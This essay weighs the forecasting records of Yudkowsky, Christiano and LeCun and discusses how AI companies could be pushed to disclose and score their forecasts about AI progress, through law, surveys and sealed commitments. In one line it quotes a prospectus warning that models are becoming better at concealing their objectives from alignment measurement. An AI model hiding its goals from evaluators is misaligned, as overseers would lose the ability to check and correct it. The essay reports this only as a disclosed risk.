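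Garfinkel's clearest evidence is two old forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cites Yudkowsky's old argument about AI redesigning itself. In a 2008 debate Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement starting this process, but progress has since depended on enormous computing power and data. Two more examples are arguments that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky overstated, so they count as mistakes only for readers who agree with Garfinkel.

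Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Critics still objected, pointing out that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and has since disowned everything he wrote in those years, and that the 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was "only a guess". They also thought one could write a similar post about any leading figure in the field.

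Garfinkel's critics were right that a list of failed predictions can't show how often someone is wrong. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence will get about ten wrong, about twice as many as Garfinkel listed. But Garfinkel had a good answer to the comparison of Yudkowsky's old forecast with a silly school essay. Yudkowsky helped to found an institute and spent years of his career on the belief that a new technology might soon kill everyone, and he now believes much the same about a different technology. Disowning the old forecast is a sign that he has learned something, but the forecast still counts as wrong.

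The nanotechnology forecast also avoids the usual problem with scoring forecasts of extinction, because people could have seen the technology arrive by 2010 and survived it.

In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that those without failures on their record have mostly avoided big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought the main reason to listen to him was to learn which ideas to take seriously.

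Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the exact probability matters a great deal to anyone deciding where to spend money. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If so, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity would matter in only one future in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50%, it would matter in half. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still make the pandemic work only a tenth as valuable as at 50%.

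Ngo would instead divide resources between several coherent worldviews, giving Yudkowsky's perhaps 15 or 20%. Each share could then fund whatever matters most according to that worldview, so an exaggerated probability would do less damage. Shah agreed this was reasonable but pointed out that someone still has to choose the shares, and a cut from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of all resources. A record of overconfidence could justify such a cut even if the ideas are good.

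Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's years of original work, but he still denied that being first to an idea makes someone the best judge of it. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it did. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it.

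Garfinkel's examples are a fair reason not to accept a 99% chance of extinction just because Yudkowsky does, but they don't show that the risk is low. Garfinkel put it at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage this century, which he called extremely high.

### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky has also made a recent numerical forecast. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests.

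In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest. Christiano had set out when he would concede in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* before the contest. His conditions included that the AI exist before the contest, keep to the students' time limits and solve enough problems completely. Both companies reported results that meet these conditions.

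Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 if we treat his forecast as exactly 16%, and Christiano's is 0.85. Both scores are poor because each man thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem has an excellent score of 0.002, but Yudkowsky gave no number to compare it with.

Christiano had also worked out in advance how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Without a gold medal, Christiano's relative weight would have grown by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds very little, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

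The smaller factor makes more sense for AI risk. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and another at 20%, a reader who trusts them equally and averages their estimates gets 57.5%. Doubling the first person's weight raises this to 70%, while a factor of 1.05 raises it to about 58.4%. A reader shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 12.5 points just because one person better predicted a school mathematics contest.

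The medal can affect that estimate more directly, by changing what people expect from AI. Christiano wrote in 2022 that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said the increase might be somewhat smaller if AI won in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. A reader can follow that reasoning without deciding which man is the better forecaster.

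Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one of those five had been harder, Christiano might have won the bet even though the systems were just as capable. AI has since solved far harder problems in mathematics, so the medal wasn't misleading about where AI was heading, but the bet was still a narrow win on one question.

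### Yann LeCun's record

If a few of Yudkowsky's old claims can count against him, sceptics' old claims can count against them too. The sceptic Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from that month, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

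| Date | LeCun's claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | However powerful it becomes, a model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong |
| March 2024 | AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can | Right when he said it |
| March 2025 | Language models "in their purest form" can't invent new things | Wrong on most readings |
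| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system | Open until January 2030 |

The first claim is the most clearly wrong. LeCun chose the example because he thought it was too obvious for anyone to bother writing down. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023, although most of its training text was older than his remark.

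*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* also records the driving claim, which describes what AI could do in 2024 and doesn't predict when that would change. The claim deserves credit as an observation, but counting it as a forecast would make a forecasting record look better than it is, as would counting many of the claims in the Gary Marcus dataset.

LeCun could defend his claim about invention by saying that the systems now solving famous mathematical problems are not pure language models, because their developers add other training methods and let many copies work together. The defence has some merit, since he specified the "purest form". But the AI that companies were building could make discoveries, and that was what most listeners wanted to know about.

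Like Garfinkel's examples, these claims are not a random sample. People remember the claim about the table because it failed so quickly. Still, the claims suggest that LeCun has been too confident about the limits of language models, much as Yudkowsky was once too confident that powerful AI was close.

LeCun's wrong predictions weaken one reason for being relaxed about AI, that today's methods can't produce anything very capable. He also expects engineers to design more advanced systems so that they stay under human control, but none of the four claims tests this. A reader could conclude that he underestimated language models and still agree with him about control.

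### When a record should transfer

A forecaster's lead on one set of questions is partly luck, and only some of the rest will carry over to a different subject. A rough formula is:

expected lead on new questions = observed lead × reliability × transfer

Reliability is the share of the observed lead that comes from skill, and transfer is the share of that skill that still helps on the new questions. Suppose the real difference in skill between two forecasters is typically about 0.02, with the same amount of luck per question as before. Reliability is then about 28% after 38 independent questions and 80% after 400. If someone leads by 0.05 after 38 questions and half of their skill transfers, we should expect a lead of 0.007 on the new questions. If they lead by 0.05 after 400 questions, we should expect a lead of 0.02.

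For extinction by 2100, nobody can measure the transfer, so people have to judge from how similar the questions are.

A forecaster's record should be a good guide to their new predictions if it covers many separate questions, and if the new outcomes have the same causes and a similar time span. Someone who has forecast several hundred varied AI results a year ahead, and done better than others, deserves extra trust about next year's results. They deserve somewhat less about which jobs AI will do in 2035, because that also depends on customers and laws, and hardly any about whether people could control a superintelligence, unless their record includes questions about control. Hundreds of good forecasts about whether safety training works, or how companies and governments respond to dangerous behaviour, would be more relevant to that last question than a perfect record of forecasting AI's scores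 on mathematics tests.

Overconfidence may carry over from one subject to another more easily than knowledge does, because it can be a habit. If events that a person calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time, it would be sensible to read their 95% chance of doom as closer to 70%. The same correction can raise a sceptic's estimate. If events that a sceptic calls 1% likely happen 5% of the time, their 1% chance of catastrophe should be read as closer to 5%. But the correction requires a measured error rate on reasonably similar questions, which neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun has.

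The next large batch of tournament answers, due in 2030, will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those people hold different views about long-term risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have been closer to the truth, but the result will favour them by a factor of only about 1.09.

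## What can be learned when a forecast is withheld

The tournament's forecasters recorded numerical forecasts in 2022, so they will find out in 2030 how accurate they were. Many people with more influence over AI have not recorded any. Some commentators refuse to give probabilities for the futures they describe, and companies order chips and plan safety work based on expectations they rarely publish.

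In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out conditions under which people are right to suspect that someone who won't share a forecast is hiding bad news.

### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose five AI companies have each estimated the chance that their next model will cause a serious accident. The estimates are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Customers know these five figures but not which company has which, and any company can publish its own figure and prove that it's genuine. If nobody publishes, customers will assume the average, 5%, for every company. The two safest companies can look safer by publishing, which makes the others look worse.

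| Estimates still unpublished | What customers assume about a silent company | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% | 5% | The companies with 1% and 3% |
| 5%, 7%, 9% | 7% | The company with 5% |
| 7%, 9% | 8% | The company with 7% |
| 9% | 9% | Nobody needs to |

The last company can stay silent, but customers now know its figure anyway.

This works only if customers know that a forecast exists. Suppose each company had only a 50% chance of having made an estimate, and customers assume an average risk of 5% for those that hadn't. Companies with estimates of 7% or 9% could then hide among the companies that had never done the work. Half of all companies would have no estimate, and another fifth would be hiding a bad one, averaging 8%. Customers should therefore assume that a silent company's risk is

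(0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 8%)/0.7 ≈ 5.9%

This suits a company with a 9% risk very well.

Fewer companies will also publish their forecasts if doing so is expensive. If the expense hurts a company as much as looking 2.5 percentage points riskier would, only the companies with forecasts of 1% and 3% will publish. Customers will assume 7% for the other three, and the company with 5% will accept looking riskier than it is. Silence also reveals little if a company is unsure of the risk. Its experts' estimates might run from 1% to 40% and change every month, although it could publish that range.

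Forecasts about AI fit the theory badly for two more reasons. A company can prove how many accidents it has had, but not what its leaders believe, so it could publish a forecast of 1% when its leaders believe 9%. People also disagree about which news is bad. A forecast that AI will soon run its own research would please many investors and alarm many regulators. A company that withholds its forecast might be hiding a late date from investors or an early one from regulators, and outsiders can't tell which.

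### Commentators who won't give a number

A commentator's silence is even weaker evidence, because most commentators never give probabilities for anything. Some also have a principled reason for withholding them. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI.

People who refuse to give a number often reveal a limit on what it would be. If a sceptic says the risk is unknowable but also calls an estimate of 10% absurd, the sceptic must think the risk is below 10%. If a campaigner won't give a number but calls AI a greater danger than nuclear war this century, the campaigner must have a higher estimate for AI than for nuclear war. An interviewer can ask for more comparisons until the range is narrow enough to be useful.

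People who say nobody can know how large the risk is can't consistently dismiss high estimates as too uncertain and then treat the risk as zero. They can't treat it as near certain either. If they never commit to a range, they shouldn't get credit later for having been right.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI announced March 2028 as its internal goal for an automated AI researcher, and Altman admitted the company might totally fail to meet it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI."

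In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) came closer to a forecast by describing an "internal belief" that AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. This is much weaker than the goal. A quarter of the research might count as a significant fraction, and Anthropic estimated that in August Claude was already leading about that share of Anthropic's research. The word "may" also gives no probability. But the statement does confirm that OpenAI has a view about 2028.

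Anthropic has been more open. When Ryan Greenblatt examined its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, he knew of no other AI company with official dates for such a system. His post for Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything at all. Dario Amodei has since offered a looser version, which is conditional and no longer mentions early 2027. AI has improved steadily as developers used more computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that powerful AI is likely if this pattern continues for "only a year or two longer".

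The clearest number comes from Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a probability of at least 60% that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds a second figure, 30% by 2027. If that means by the end of 2027, the two figures imply a third. Should 2027 end without such a system, Clark ought to give 2028 a probability of about

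(0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 43%

If he still says 60% in January 2028, he will need to explain what new evidence raised his estimate.

The event needs a tighter definition. In the essay, Clark describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described telling a system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". A system might fit the first description but never the second, because no company lets it try. Clark also expects the first demonstrations to use smaller models, because the most advanced ones are so expensive to train, and a grader would have to decide whether a small model counts.

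Clark thinks AI research is mostly methodical engineering, in which people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could automate the work without having radical new ideas. In one test he cites, AI systems train small models to do better on various tasks. The best systems scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers. In another, which involves making a training program run faster, Anthropic's models improved from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The second result is more impressive, but speed is easy to measure, and there is no similar measure for deciding which research to pursue.

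Clark says this evidence is mainly public, so the 60% doesn't show what Anthropic's private results imply. He probably wouldn't have published that estimate if those results strongly contradicted it. He also speaks for himself, and Greenblatt warns that many Anthropic employees may not agree even with the company's official prediction.

Axios reports that Anthropic promised to publish more detail about how AI tools have sped up its work. Anthropic's September estimate of Claude's share of research was a step towards keeping that promise. Its risk reports on particular models are less useful as forecasts. In a 2025 pilot report, for example, it concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible, and it gave no probability.

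### What American courts do with forecasts

Companies have legal reasons to be vague. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue projection or a plan for a future product, if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also generally can't win if they can't prove the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

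The Act covers only companies that already file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October for such an offering, so the Act would not protect a forecast in that filing. Anthropic could still rely on an older judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings beside a forecast can keep it from being misleading.

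Courts also dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A claim to be "leading the way to a brighter future with AI" would probably qualify. Anthropic's 2025 prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would be harder to dismiss as puffery, because it includes an event and a date. So a cautious lawyer might remove the details needed to score a forecast.

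Stating an honest probability should be legally safer than executives may fear. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Omnicare* case that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who gives a probability of 60%, believes it and explains the reasons for it has a good defence, though defending a lawsuit is expensive even if they win.

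Withholding a forecast often carries even less legal risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that investors can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission. They can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading, as when, in the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents he had dessert. The law for registration statements such as Anthropic's is stricter, because investors can also sue if a company omits important facts that SEC rules require. Those rules require companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to affect the business, but they don't require a date for AI that can replace researchers.

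### "Could" in a prospectus

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page S-1 filing, compared with 38 pages in a filing of more than 250 from the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes a further warning that the models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety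 measures.

None of these warnings includes a probability or a deadline. Nolan also reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25%. An investor who reads only that something "could" happen can't tell a risk of that size from one of 0.1%.

The filing followed a few weeks of public argument. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning about "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. According to The State of AI, a commentary website, this left the company's lawyers with two bad choices. If they used the staff's terms, every opposing lawyer would have a document in which the company conceded that its product might be catastrophically dangerous. If they played the danger down, one of the company's safety leads would be on record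 contradicting them. The word "could" avoids both problems because it is compatible with almost any probability.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger quite a lot. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Investors have an interest in knowing when the company expects this to work, but Anthropic's mid-2026 report dated the same stage "20XX?".

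### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Amodei, whose company supported the law, says its purpose is to have developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break the law by publishing a reassuring assessment it had no basis for, but not by withholding its forecast of when AI will run its research.

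The EU comes closer to requiring forecasts. In the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies agree to define tiers of risk and to estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to state their assumptions.

The code is voluntary, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Companies define their own tiers and send their estimates to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary of their safety frameworks, and only where that helps to manage the risks. Still, outsiders now know that the companies that signed should have such forecasts, so if one of them publishes none, they should assume it is withholding a forecast rather than that it never made one.

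### Employees who bet on what they know

Employees can reveal a company's secrets by betting on them. In early 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket (Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired's report). OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know whether they concerned AI's abilities or something routine like a launch date.

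American prosecutors have charged a Google engineer who allegedly used inside information about what people were searching for to make more than $1 million betting on Polymarket (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026) describes a similar case at an accounting firm.

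Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says prediction markets courted people with inside information because their bets add a "signal". For example, if the price of a share in "new model this month" jumps from 20 to 70 cents, outsiders may learn what the company wouldn't tell them. But they can't distinguish an employee's knowledge from a rumour, and other traders will leave if they keep losing to insiders. An employee who has bet on a late release also has a reason to delay it. By June 2026, the markets were trying to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

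These bets are also least informative about the long-term questions that matter most. An employee who knows next week's launch date can collect winnings within days, while one who expects AI to run the company's research in 2028 would have to tie up money for years. An internal market that uses points instead of money, like the one American intelligence agencies ran, would be a better way to find out what employees know. The company could publish the prices a year later.

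### Sealed forecasts

A company can also commit to a forecast now and reveal it later. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published the scrambled letters of a Latin sentence about springs, and two years later he unscrambled them to show that he had already known the law. The modern version uses a hash function, a public procedure such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text that gives the same string.

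Suppose a company writes, "We see a 35% chance that AI will run our research without human help by 31 December 2028." It adds a long random number, runs the text through a cryptographic hash function and publishes only the resulting string. In 2029 it publishes the sentence and the random number, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. Without the random number, a competitor who guessed the wording could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the strings matched.

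The string proves that the company hasn't changed its forecast, but not that the forecast was sincere or the only one. A company could seal one forecast of 10% and another of 90%, then open only the more accurate one. To prevent this, an outside body could register one forecast per question with a fixed opening date, and give a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, to any forecast the company refused to open. Sealing also doesn't help legislators who need the number before 2029.

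### Surveys, evaluators and progress reports

Confidential staff surveys can give an answer sooner, and would show how many employees agree with their leaders. At the moment outsiders hear mostly from those who resign or speak out. Some employees may fear that a lawyer or manager will trace their answers, but an old method can protect them. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Do you think there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe?" Those who get heads say yes whatever they believe, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a yes doesn't prove what any one person believes. If 65% of 400 employees say yes, about 50 percentage points come from those who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of the staff think the chance is above 10%, give or take around five points.

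Employees who own shares may still skew their answers if they know investors will see the total. An outside organisation should run the survey and choose the questions, because a company that wrote its own could leave out awkward ones.

If outside evaluators have access to a company's records, grading its old forecasts would be more useful than reading its current ones. Suppose an evaluator found that a company had made 200 internal forecasts about its models over two years, and that events it called 80% likely had happened only 55% of the time. Publishing that result would reveal no trade secrets, and regulators could use it to judge how far to trust the company's plans. The evaluator would need every forecast, not a selection, and should ignore the trivial ones.

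Amodei wants the law to require independent testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including AI research that could accelerate the other three. Such tests would show what a model can do now, but his proposal wouldn't require companies to say when they expect the next dangerous ability. OpenAI's proposal wouldn't either. OpenAI says that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself, while protecting security and proprietary information.

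Progress reports are still valuable, because outsiders can use them to make their own forecasts. A regulator could make them much better by also asking companies to forecast each measure they report, such as the share of research that AI leads. A company would give the values it thinks the measure has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below in twelve months, and the report a year later would show how well it did. The company would already have the data and would have to define the measure anyway.

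### What publication costs

Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason for companies to withhold some forecasts. If a company's published probability for 2028 jumped from 20% to 60% in a month, competitors would know that an experiment had worked and might guess which one. Rounding forecasts to broad bands or publishing them a few months late would hide most of this information.

Publishing forecasts can also encourage hype and racing. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money and recruit staff, and Axios calls Anthropic's talk of self-improving AI partly "a positioning play". A rival planning for 2032 might cut its safety testing to catch up if it learned that its main competitor expected 2028. Scoring forecasts would discourage exaggeration only if investors cared about the scores, and a company that needs money this year may not care about a poor Brier score in 2029. Secrecy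 doesn't reliably prevent racing, because companies that can't see each other's forecasts may assume the worst.

Legal exposure is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. Legislators could shield a company from liability for probabilities it files with a regulator, including before it sells shares to the public, unless it didn't believe them. The regulator could read the forecasts immediately, and the public could get a sealed copy that opens on a fixed date. Until then, the public would still rely on the regulator to act on an alarming forecast in time.
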